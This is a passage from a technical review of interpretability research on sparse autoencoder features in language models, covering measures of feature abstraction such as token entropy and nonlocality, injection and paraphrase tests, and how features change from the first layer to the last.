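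The Opus scores also measure something different from the correlations that Bricken and colleagues reported. The correlations penalise a feature both for firing on unrelated text and for failing to fire on its subject. The Opus scores cover only text on which a feature fires, so a feature is not penalised for missing most of its subject. They also do not reward abstraction, since a feature that fires only on the word "alone" can score 3 every time if its description is "the word 'alone'". The scores from the two studies therefore cannot show whether Sonnet's features are more abstract than those of the one-layer model.

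Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) later measured how often features miss text they should respond to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, they gave a language model examples of text that activates a feature, asked it for ten similar passages, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They examined 1,347 features with high interpretability scores from a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. Eighty-two of them fired on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people judged that 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

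Only about 6% of these interpretable features therefore missed half or more of the similar text. But abstract features may do worse than this. Tian and colleagues left out nearly 80% of the features they sampled from this dictionary, because those features were too rare or often failed to fire on excerpts of about 20 tokens. The length limit could exclude features that depend on a longer passage, such as a description of a dilemma. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for the Sonnet features.

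### OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionaries

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported similar findings for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on the model's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised in predicting the next token. Their autoencoder kept a fixed number of the largest activations at each token and set the rest to zero, in place of an L1 penalty. Changes to the dictionary's starting values and training loss kept dead features down to 7%, a far lower share than in the largest Sonnet dictionary.

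Some of the GPT-4 features fire on the same concept in several languages, and others fire on technical concepts such as algebraic rings. Gao and colleagues found that the features in GPT-4 were generally more complex than those in GPT-2 Small, where their examples included features for text inside quotation marks and for breaks in a repeated pattern. This finding, from a different company and a different training method, supports the idea that larger models have more abstract features. But the researchers came across these examples during the project and don't describe testing them the way the code-error feature was tested. The dictionaries for the two models also came from different relative depths.

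For a more systematic evaluation, the team assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. Unlike the Opus scores, this method penalises a feature for missing cases. On GPT-4, the results improved as the dictionary trained, and were better than those from individual dimensions of the residual stream. But the method can only find concepts that researchers have thought of in advance.

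Gao and colleagues also warn that descriptions can make features look more general than they are. In an example from earlier OpenAI work, a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a description that covers every "stop" still gets a high interpretability score. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, where features are more specific.

Many GPT-4 features were also less clear than the examples suggest. When the team looked at random activations instead of only the strongest, a large fraction of them, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning well enough. The team hoped that better methods and larger dictionaries would solve this. They also used passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

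## What "abstract" means and how it can be measured

The interpretability scores in the two Anthropic studies do not measure abstraction. Measuring it is hard, partly because researchers use "abstract" for at least four properties that do not always occur together.

Token independence means a feature fires on many different vocabulary items. The one-layer model's "P" feature has no token independence. Reliance on context means the activation depends on both earlier text and the current token. Invariance means the feature keeps firing when the same content appears in another wording, language or medium. Reference to a concept means the feature represents what a text is about, or what a program does, rather than its spelling or layout.

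Different claims about Claude 3 Sonnet concern different properties in this list. Templeton and colleagues are describing invariance when they call their features multilingual and multimodal. The tests of the addition feature show that it relies on context, and the tests of the code-error feature are evidence that it refers to a concept.

### Token distribution entropy

Token independence is the easiest of the four to measure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took the passages where a feature is most active and added up its activation on each vocabulary item. If $A_v$ is the total for item $v$, the token distribution entropy is

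$$H_{\text{token}} = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v, \qquad p_v = \frac{A_v}{\sum_w A_w}$$

A feature that fires on only one token has $p_v = 1$ for that token, so its entropy is 0 bits. If 90% of the activation falls on one token and 10% on another, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. An even spread over 64 tokens gives 6 bits, because $\log_2 64 = 6$.

Another version of the measure ignores how strong the activations are. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, counted how often a feature fires on each vocabulary item and computed the entropy of those counts. A feature that fires only on "the" and "this", equally often but nine times as strongly on "the", scores 0.47 bits by total activation and 1 bit by counts. Entropies from studies that use different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

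Heap and colleagues caution that this entropy does not directly measure abstractness. A feature can also fire on many tokens because it has no clear meaning, as one of their controls shows. They replaced each token's encoding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, so the model received no consistent information about which word it was processing. The resulting features had consistently high entropy, but descriptions of them predicted where they fired little better than chance.

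Even among features that people can describe, those with similar entropy can have very different content. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random starting points, then compared features that reappeared in nearly every dictionary with features that reappeared in almost none. Both groups had a low-entropy cluster and a high-entropy cluster. But the reproducible features ranged from single words to concepts that can be expressed in many ways, while the others ranged from punctuation and formatting to word fragments.

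### Feature nonlocality

A second measure covers reliance on context. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, start with a passage that ends at position $T$, where feature $a$ fires with activation $z_a(T)$. Let $\mathbf{x}_t$ be the encoding of the token at position $t$, before the first layer. The influence of that position on the feature is

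$$J_a(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_a(T)}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} \right\rVert_2^2$$

This is large if a small change to the token's encoding would change the feature's activation a lot. Dividing by the total turns the influences into shares that add up to 1, and the nonlocality is the entropy of those shares:

$$H_a = -\sum_t p_a(t)\log_2 p_a(t), \qquad p_a(t) = \frac{J_a(t)}{\sum_{t'} J_a(t')}$$

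The formula is the same as for token entropy, with positions in the text in place of vocabulary items. The nonlocality is 0 bits if all the influence comes from one position, and $\log_2 128 = 7$ bits if it comes equally from 128 positions. In most of their experiments, Lin and colleagues used windows of 128 tokens, including the one on which the feature fires, and averaged the result over 32 of the feature's strongest activations. The calculation requires no labelled examples or language-model judge.

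In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scores about 1 bit, equivalent to two positions mattering equally. A feature for relative clauses scores 3.2 bits, equivalent to about nine positions, and a feature for expressions of uncertainty scores 5 bits, equivalent to 32.

A feature's score is partly stable across different kinds of text. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features by nonlocality separately on Wikipedia text, school mathematics problems and Python code. In Gemma 2 2B, the rankings from different kinds of text correlated at 0.71 to 0.92. In Llama 3 8B they agreed much less, with average correlations of 0.40 to 0.61 depending on the layer. The scores also depend on the length of the window and on how researchers treat its first position, which receives unusually high attention in many models. Scores are comparable only when these settings match.

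Nonlocality measures where the relevant information comes from, but not what the feature uses it for. A feature that counts the items in a list may depend on as many positions as one that recognises an argument. The measure is also based on very small changes to the encodings, which can have a different effect from replacing a whole word.

### Where the four properties come apart

This table applies the four properties to features from the two Anthropic studies. Its entries are inferred from what each feature fires on, without measuring either entropy.

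| Feature | Token entropy | Nonlocality | Does it survive a change of wording or language? | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "P" at the start of a word | Zero | Low | No | A token |
| Arabic script | High | Low | Only if the new text is in Arabic script | A script |
| "The" in mathematics | Low | Higher | Only if "the" is still there | A token within a subject |
| Position in a list | High | High | Only if the list remains a list | A layout |
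| Golden Gate Bridge | Fairly low in English text | Fairly low where the text names the bridge | Yes, in several languages and in images | A particular thing |
| Functions that add | High | High | Partly tested | What code does |

The Arabic-script feature would look abstract by token entropy alone. If it fired evenly on 64 different tokens, its entropy would be 6 bits. But it would not fire if the text were translated into English. It also needs little context, since most Arabic tokens reveal the script by themselves.

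The feature for "the" in mathematics is close to the reverse. With 90% of its activation on "the", it would score around half a bit, like a feature for a single word. But it also depends on earlier words, so its nonlocality should be higher.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature might not score highly on either measure. If its strongest activations were spread evenly over the tokens "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", its token entropy would be 1.6 bits, far below the 6 bits of the Arabic example. Those three words also provide most of the information needed, so the nonlocality could be modest. The feature's distinctive property is its invariance, which neither entropy measures. Passages from a mostly English collection of text would not reveal that the feature also fires on the bridge's name in Japanese.

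Features for positions in a list should score high on both entropies even though they only track layout, because they fire on many different items and the model must use earlier items to work out the position. High scores on both entropies are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to represent a concept, and researchers have to test the feature on text designed to make it fail.

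### Injection and paraphrase tests

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, developed a systematic version of such tests. Earlier researchers had looked for features that are more active on written-out reasoning than on other text, and interpreted them as reasoning features. But written-out reasoning also contains many stock expressions, such as "wait" and "let's break down", so a feature that detects only those expressions would also be more active on it.

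Ma and colleagues therefore set three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text. It must not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning. And it must keep firing when the same reasoning is worded differently.

Their main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The models were two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each combination, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text.

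The injection test checks for false alarms. The team found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of ordinary text. One method put three tokens at the front, for example, while others scattered them or inserted short phrases. The size of the effect is

$$d = \frac{\text{mean activation with injection} - \text{mean activation without}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

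A feature counts as token-driven if $d$ is at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it is from 0.5 to 0.8, and weakly token-driven if it is from 0.2 to 0.5. A feature with a smaller or statistically insignificant effect counts as context-dependent. For each feature, the team used the injection method that had the largest effect.

In each combination, between 45 and 90 of the 100 features responded at least weakly, and between 23 and 66 showed a large effect. These results are a serious problem for the original interpretation, because three tokens make up less than 5% of a passage.

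The same experiments provide evidence that token independence does not prevent false alarms, since a feature can fire on a wide range of tokens and still need only a few of them to activate it. Ma and colleagues calculated the share of each feature's activation that fell on its 30 most activating tokens. On a set of mathematics problems, the features from one layer of the smaller Gemma model had the lowest average share (40%), but 90 of the 100 responded to injection. In a layer of the larger Gemma model, the average share was slightly higher (46%), but only 45 features responded.

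In a harder test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro examined, for each combination, up to 20 of the features that had passed the injection test. It proposed a pattern that each feature might detect and wrote texts meant to disprove the reasoning interpretation. A text that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning counted as a false alarm if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase of reasoning on which the feature had fired strongly counted as a miss if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini could write five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds.

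None of the 248 features tested in this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One had fired on a solution in which the writer planned, in the first person, each step of working out how many stickers a girl has left after giving away four of her seven. It missed a paraphrase that did the same subtraction without the first-person planning. It also fired on an account of someone who "first comprehensively filtered the water supply". According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects a style that combines "I", words like "first", and adverbs such as "effectively".

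These are strong results against the features tested, but the standard is strict. Gemini needed only a few counterexamples, which do not show how often a feature fails on ordinary text. Some of the paraphrases also seem to remove the reasoning along with the wording. One paraphrase listed for the sticker feature just states how healthcare benefits from machine learning, and a genuine reasoning feature might reasonably stay off there. Ma and colleagues add that a feature could respond partly to a phrase and partly to reasoning, or that the model could spread the relevant information over many features.

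They also give a mathematical reason why a sparse dictionary might favour stock phrases. Suppose that the activation vector on reasoning text is

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait". The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and is spread over $n$ other directions. Even if the dictionary has a feature for every one of these perpendicular directions, the L1 penalty shrinks each component by $\lambda/2$ and sets components smaller than that to zero.

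With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, for example, the cue keeps an activation of 0.9 however large $n$ is. The features lose most of the varied part, because each of its components has a typical size of only $1/\sqrt{n}$. They keep about 15% of its squared length with 100 directions, about 1% with 400, and 0.04% with 900. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of activations, like those OpenAI used for GPT-4.

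This argument explains why a dictionary would lose something that the model represents in many slightly different ways, but it does not imply that the dictionary keeps only words. If a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge along one stable direction in every language, that direction serves as $\mathbf{v}_1$, and the dictionary keeps it just as easily. Concrete subjects may therefore be easier to capture in a single feature than activities like reasoning.

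Templeton and colleagues had tried small, hand-made versions of both tests on Sonnet. They placed "rihgt" in walking directions, which resembles an injection, and used the opening sentence about the bridge in several languages, which resembles a paraphrase.

### How well nonlocality agrees with these tests

Lin and colleagues used both tests to check whether nonlocality tracks abstraction. They repeated the injection experiment on the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Their results closely matched the original classification, with 46 of 100 features token-driven in both. They then extended the experiment to three more layers and a second set of dictionaries.

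Features with higher nonlocality were less prone to false alarms. The correlation between nonlocality and the effect of injection ranged from −0.39 to −0.46 across layers. When one context-dependent feature and one token-driven feature were picked at random, the context-dependent one had higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The measure is better at comparing groups than at classifying individual features. The averages for the two classes differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 bits on a scale of 7. Even the token-driven features averaged more than 4 bits, so no obvious threshold separates the two classes.

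For paraphrases, Lin and colleagues used a score instead of searching for counterexamples. They measured how much of a feature's activation remained after they paraphrased a passage, and subtracted how much remained after they shuffled its tokens. They first removed the feature's activation on unrelated text from both measurements. A positive score means that the feature depends more on the meaning of the passage than on which words are present.

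Across 96 features, this score had a weak correlation of 0.27 with nonlocality. The introduction to their paper describes this as a correlation with misses, but the score measures robustness, so features with higher nonlocality tended to miss paraphrases less often. The score may also underrate topic features, which could stay active in shuffled text because all the topical words are still there.

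This is reasonable evidence that nonlocality helps distinguish features that need context from features that a few tokens can trigger, but much weaker evidence that it identifies features representing concepts. Ma and colleagues tested 20 of the 23 context-dependent features selected with the mathematics problems, in the same model and at one of the same layers, and none qualified as a reasoning feature. The features that nonlocality tends to rank higher can therefore still be style detectors.

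### Why good descriptions and successful steering are not enough

Automated interpretability is even less informative about abstraction. Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the feature fires on marked tokens in other passages. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

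A model with random weights has learned nothing about the world, so these scores cannot be evidence of learned concepts. But the features of the random models did tend to have lower token entropy than those of trained models and to fire on one or a few tokens, much like the features Bricken and colleagues found in their shuffled one-layer model.

The wording of a feature's description is not a reliable guide to how abstract the feature is either. Lin and colleagues found three features in Gemma 2 2B with very similar descriptions, all about conditional language and uncertainty or possibility, but with nonlocalities of 5.1, 3.2 and 1.4 bits. The 5.1-bit feature depends on a long stretch of text, while the 1.4-bit feature may respond to little more than a word like "might".

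Steering can be similarly misleading. Lin and colleagues examined 25 features that another team's method selects for defending a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Of these features, 21 had a nonlocality of zero, because they fired almost exclusively on the first token of a harmful request when it appeared on its own. Yet steering with the 25 features made the model better at resisting harmful requests hidden among harmless questions and answers, which could be mistaken for evidence that they detect harmful intent.

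Those 21 features were responsible for the improvement. Steering with them raised the share of attacks that the model resisted from 51% to 91%, while steering with the four features that responded to content left it at 50%. A random direction of the same strength raised it to 63%. The 21 features had a large and useful effect on behaviour even though they marked little more than the start of a text. Since steering can work with features that are not abstract, the steering experiments with Sonnet's code-error and addition features are not evidence that those features are abstract.

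## How features change from the first layer to the last

Claude 3 Sonnet and the one-layer model differ in so many ways that comparing them can't separate the causes. Comparing layers within one model removes most of these differences, because the training data, vocabulary and model size stay the same and only the amount of processing before and after the dictionary changes. Several groups have made this comparison in open models, using token distribution entropy, nonlocality or related measures.

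### Nonlocality rises through the first half

Lin and colleagues measured nonlocality in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, using residual-stream dictionaries and text from Wikipedia. Average nonlocality rises through the early layers and levels off around layers 13 to 16, about halfway through the model. Features in later layers typically draw on no wider a stretch of text than features in the middle layers.

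The team found curves of the same shape in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For the three largest models, they also compared Wikipedia text with school mathematics problems and Python code. The curves for the three kinds of text nearly coincide, with mathematics slightly higher and code slightly lower.

The 64-token windows used for Gemma cap the score at 6 bits, which could in principle explain the plateau. To test the effect of window size, Lin and colleagues varied the amount of preceding text in one long document from a few tokens to a few thousand. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, nonlocality rose at first and then levelled off well below the maximum. If the window had caused the plateau, the scores should have kept rising as the window grew, although one document is a small sample.

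The rise in nonlocality seems to come from the model's activations rather than from the dictionary. Nonlocality can also be computed for the whole residual stream vector, without a dictionary, and it follows broadly the same curve as it does for the features.

A feature's score becomes less stable with depth. In Gemma, the average correlation between feature rankings from different kinds of text falls from 0.88 in layer 5 to 0.72 in layer 20. Measurement noise accounts for some of this decline, and correcting for it gives correlations of 0.89 and 0.81. The kind of text therefore affects how far back a feature reaches somewhat more in deep layers than in early ones.

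Lin and colleagues call the trend suggestive but not conclusive evidence that later layers process more contextual and semantic information. Their caution is justified because attention mixes information from different positions at every layer, even in a network with random weights, so nonlocality might rise without any learning. Separating the effect of learning from the effect of stacking layers requires an untrained control with the same number of layers.

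### Random networks stay at the level of tokens

Heap and colleagues ran this kind of control for token entropy, comparing five versions of each of their Pythia models:

| Version | What it keeps from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Random layers | The token encodings and the output matrix; all other weights are random |
| Fully random | Only the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
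| Before training | Nothing; these are the weights with which Pythia's training began |
| Noise control | All the weights, but each occurrence of a token gets a new random encoding |

The team trained a separate dictionary on the residual stream at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions and kept the 32 strongest activations at each token. The team then sampled 100 features per dictionary and computed their token entropy from the passages that activated them most.

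In the trained models, token entropy rises from layer to layer, but in the versions with random weights, the features do not become more complex with depth. Passing a text through many layers therefore does not spread features over more vocabulary items unless the layers have been trained.

In layer 20 of a fully random version of Pythia 6.9B, one feature fires on "Stark" in the name of the town of Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark". A language model described this feature more abstractly, as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. In layer 24 of another random version, a feature fires on the word "tasks", whether the text is about cryptocurrency or mitochondria.

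The trained model also has a layer 0 feature that fires on the single word "Security". A layer 8 feature is described as relating to economic concepts, development and business. But its three strongest examples all contain the phrase "Economic Development", so even this feature may be narrower than its description. A few examples are not enough to establish how abstract the trained features are, and the averages are better evidence.

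The control shows that high entropy can also come from noise, so Heap and colleagues compared each feature's entropy with its interpretability score. In the random versions, features that fire on more tokens tend to have worse descriptions. This trend is weaker in the trained model, which also has features that fire on many different tokens and still match their descriptions well. These features are harder to explain by noise, and they behave as expected of features that respond to meaning.

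There is a simple reason why random layers would keep token features intact. Suppose that a token's encoding is a sparse sum of directions,

$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $\mathbf{z}$ contains mostly zeros and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

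The directions have changed, but the same sparse $\mathbf{z}$ still describes the vector, so a dictionary can still find one feature per token after the multiplication. This argument doesn't cover the nonlinear steps in real layers. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that a random MLP preserved the sparse structure and perhaps strengthened it, but they did not establish which effect explains the results in Pythia.

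The trend does not seem to depend on how long the dictionaries were trained. For Pythia 1B, entropy followed the same pattern across layers with 1 million training tokens as with 1 billion, although the shorter training gave much poorer reconstructions.

The single-token features in the shuffled one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues are consistent with this. The model's other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or of text in the typesetting language LaTeX, and the team could not interpret them.

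Single-token features can thus appear in a network that has learned nothing, whether it has one layer or many. In the shuffled model, however, the team found no context features that it could interpret, such as those for DNA or for "the" in mathematics. The trained one-layer model had already learned to combine tokens with their surroundings, so its features are not the least that a dictionary can find.

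### Counting token types in medical records

The clearest counts by layer come from a model of medical records rather than ordinary language. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studies a transformer with eight layers and 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next event in a patient's record. Each event, such as a diagnosis of sepsis or a blood test result in the highest fifth of values, is one token. The vocabulary for INSPECT, a dataset of outpatient records, has only 220 tokens.

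The team trained dictionaries of 3,072 features at ten points in the residual stream. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer. Reconstruction of the activations was least accurate at layer 6.

| Features in the INSPECT dictionaries | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on a single token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Confined to one clinical category | 85.3% | 4.4% |

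The layer-6 features are broad, but for 92.2% of them, more than half of the activation falls in one category, such as laboratory tests or medication. In a dictionary for intensive-care records, one layer-6 feature responds to a treatment that no single token represents. It fires on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors combine to sedate patients on ventilators.

However, the size of the contrast is partly due to the starting point. At layer 0, attention has not yet run, so the vector represents the current event and a dictionary can find little except tokens. The same applies to layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, where *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* finds 91% of that model's single-token features. The MLP in the one-layer model comes after a round of attention, so layer 1 of the medical model would be a fairer comparison, but Sainsbury and colleagues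 report these counts only for layers 0 and 6.

The small vocabulary also makes the numbers hard to apply to English, since 29.9 types are about one in seven of all the tokens the model can read. Deeper features are less reproducible. Across three training runs with different random starting points, 42.3% of layer-0 features recurred, but only 21.0% of layer-6 features did. A layer's average feature breadth is therefore probably more reliable than the identity of any one feature in it.

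Some features in the middle of a model are still narrow. In the medical model, one layer-6 feature responds mainly to sodium levels in the normal range, and another has 84% of its activation on the blood thinner warfarin.

Language models have similar exceptions. Ma and colleagues examined candidate reasoning features from layers near the middle of several models. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of these features had more than half of their activation on just 30 tokens. The average share was highest in layer 27 of Gemma 3 12B, where 30 tokens accounted for 71% of a feature's activation. These percentages cover only the candidate features, not all features in those layers. Even so, a feature's position in the middle of a model is no evidence that it is abstract.

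### Late layers turn towards the next token

A model must end by predicting a token, so the trend away from tokens need not continue through the last layers. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) decomposed the activations of four small BERT models, an older kind of transformer trained to fill in missing words, and estimated how many features are active at once in each layer. The number was lowest at the input, rose with depth and fell again in the last layers. Deng and colleagues suggested that the final layers keep only the key features for the prediction. This was only an early hint of a reversal, because their measure counts active features without regard to what they represent.

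Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested the idea more directly by comparing each feature with the model's vocabulary. They did not need any text for this, only the weights. For a feature with encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, they computed two lists of scores, each with one entry per vocabulary item:

$$\mathbf{e}_i = W_{\text{embed}}\,\mathbf{w}_i, \qquad \mathbf{u}_i = \mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

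The matrix $W_{\text{embed}}$ holds the token encodings, so a high entry in $\mathbf{e}_i$ means that the corresponding token's encoding tends to switch the feature on. A high entry in $\mathbf{u}_i$ means that the feature directly makes the corresponding token more likely to come next. The calculation of $\mathbf{u}_i$ resembles the one Bricken and colleagues used to find which tokens the Arabic-script feature promotes.

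A feature counts as matching tokens if the ten highest-scoring tokens in its list have similar spellings and similar encodings, and the scores of the top 100 are concentrated on a few tokens. The thresholds for these tests are partly a matter of choice, so the exact percentages matter less than their rise and fall across layers. That pattern changed little when Liu and Deng moderately raised or lowered the thresholds.

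| Part of the model | Llama 3.1 8B: features that match input tokens | Llama 3.1 8B: features that match output tokens | Gemma 2: either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layers | Very many | Almost none | Many |
| Around layer 11 of 32 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Fewer |
| Last layers | Almost none | More than 50% in the final layer | Many again |

In Llama, the early features recognise tokens and the late ones predict them. In Gemma 2, both measures are high in the early and late layers and lower in the middle. This pattern is less informative because Gemma uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to score the next one, which makes the two lists nearly the same. The method therefore cannot distinguish recognition from prediction, but the high values at the start probably reflect recognition and those at the end prediction, as in Llama.

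Liu and Deng also tested the output side by switching off features that matched output tokens in running models and measuring the change in the logit of each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features of similar strength that did not match tokens. $\mathbf{u}_i$ is a less reliable guide to what early features do, because it leaves out any effects they might have through later layers.

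These results can be compatible with the plateau in nonlocality, because nonlocality and token entropy describe what activates a feature, while $\mathbf{u}_i$ describes what the feature does to the output. A late feature that promotes only the token "Sacramento" may still depend on information from a whole paragraph, and it may fire on many different words that can come just before the name. It would then have high nonlocality and high token entropy. These two measures could therefore miss much of the change in the last layers.

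A feature that promotes particular output tokens can also correspond to a meaning those tokens share. One feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, two-thirds of the way through the model, promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "refrigeration". Another promotes "your" and its equivalents in several languages.

The middle layers differ in how their features affect attention. Liu and Deng calculated how strongly each feature's direction would affect attention in the next layer, either through what a position attends to or through how much attention it receives from later positions. In Gemma 2, these effects were most strongly positive in the middle layers, and features that did not match tokens tended to have larger effects. In Llama, the effects were negative in almost every layer but were also greatest in magnitude in the middle.

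This supports the idea that deep models use middle-layer features for further computation. It is only indirect evidence that those features are abstract, because a feature that marks the start of a sentence could strongly affect attention without representing any concept.

### A layer that is both first and last

The one-layer model has no middle layers. Its MLP is the first after the input and, as Bricken and colleagues point out, also the last before the output. So the conditions that favour token-recognising features at the start of Llama and those that favour token-predicting features at the end both apply to it.

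Many of the features found in 2023, including those for "pone" and for "the" in mathematics, both recognise a token and predict what follows it. Such features would be unsurprising in the first or last layers of a deep model.

The two Anthropic studies compare the only layer of a one-layer model, which is both its first and its last, with a middle layer of Sonnet. Some of the difference between their features would probably also appear between Sonnet's middle layer and its first or last layer. The team's informal impression that the last layer of its eight-layer model resembled the one-layer model agrees with measurements in other models.

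The argument has limits, because neither end of a deep model is an exact counterpart of the one-layer MLP. The first MLP of a deep model has many layers after it, so it can produce features that don't directly help predict the next token but are useful to later layers. The last MLP receives vectors that many earlier layers have processed, so it could predict a name from a fact the model computed ten layers earlier, which the one-layer model cannot do. A layer's position at the edge of the network explains why so many of its features would concern tokens, but not how abstract the features in the middle will be, which may differ greatly between a small model and a large one.

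### The closest test so far

The best comparison with the one-layer model would use a dictionary for the first MLP of a deep model, since each MLP receives the result of a single round of attention. If the deep model's first-layer features resembled the one-layer model's features from 2023, layer position would explain much of the difference between the two Anthropic studies. If they were clearly more abstract, the larger model's size or training would matter even in the first layer.

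Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope provide much of the material for this test. They are public collections of dictionaries for the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models, and they cover MLPs as well as the residual stream. But Lin and colleagues used residual-stream dictionaries for their curves, and so did Heap and colleagues. None of the layer-by-layer studies described here computed token entropy or nonlocality for a dictionary of the first MLP in a deep model.

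Less direct evidence suggests that token-in-context features, which are very common in the one-layer model, are not limited to models with one layer. Bricken and colleagues report that an earlier dictionary for one MLP of a six-layer model contained such a feature for the dollar sign in LaTeX equations.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* compares MLP dictionaries from different layers of Llama 3.2 1B. The English-specific features in layers 0 and 2 mainly concern punctuation, function words, parts of words and common short phrases. Those in layers 4 and 8 respond more to longer phrases, clauses and idioms. In layer 15, the last layer, they include features for lists, for formal or conversational style, and for the flow of a dialogue.

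The early layers fit the expected pattern well, but features in the last layer do not obviously become token-specific again. This evidence is weaker than a measurement because it summarises descriptions written by a language model. Such descriptions can make a feature sound broader than it is. They also describe when a feature fires, not which tokens it promotes, so they might not show a shift towards output tokens. The comparison also deliberately excludes features that respond to the same thing in several languages.

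Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders on the first six MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, instead of rebuilding a single set of activations. They searched for features that detect particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the strongest example of the best transcoder feature was the phrase itself. For individual neurons, the figure was close to zero. Early MLP dictionaries evidently contain many features for specific short sequences, but the search covered only phrases and did not measure how many features do something else.

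In the same study, Shabalin and Piotrowski counted how often the active transcoder features closely matched a single neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, such features made up almost none of the activity in the early layers, but more than half from the middle of the model onwards. The early layers resemble the one-layer model in this way too, since Bricken and colleagues found no single neuron that matched their features for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA or base64. The resemblance is loose, because the one-layer model had only 512 neurons of a simpler type, and a shortage of neurons could also explain the lack of matches.

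Dictionaries trained on MLPs are also easier to compare in early layers, where more of their features fire. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), many features of the MLP dictionaries never fired. In some cases, less than half of a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons was active enough to interpret. But in the early layers, a large fraction of the features were active. A test on the first MLP would therefore be less likely to confuse a change in the model with a failure of the dictionary, though it would still need the same text, window length and kind of autoencoder for both models.

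## What the model's depth, size and training data add

Depth, size and training data usually change together from one language model to another, so experiments on trained models rarely separate their effects. Depth is the easiest to isolate, because theorists have proved limits on what a single layer can compute, whatever its weights and training data.

### What a single layer can compute

Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector that enters the one-layer model's MLP at position $T$ is

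$$\mathbf{r}_T = \mathbf{x}_T + \sum_h V_h \sum_{t \le T} a_{h,t}\,\mathbf{x}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the encoding of the token at position $t$, and $V_h$ is a fixed matrix for attention head $h$. The weights $a_{h,t}$ are positive and sum to 1 for each head. The MLP therefore receives the current token plus one weighted mix of tokens from each head. Each $\mathbf{x}_t$ describes only one token, so a feature at one position cannot use a feature the model computed at another.

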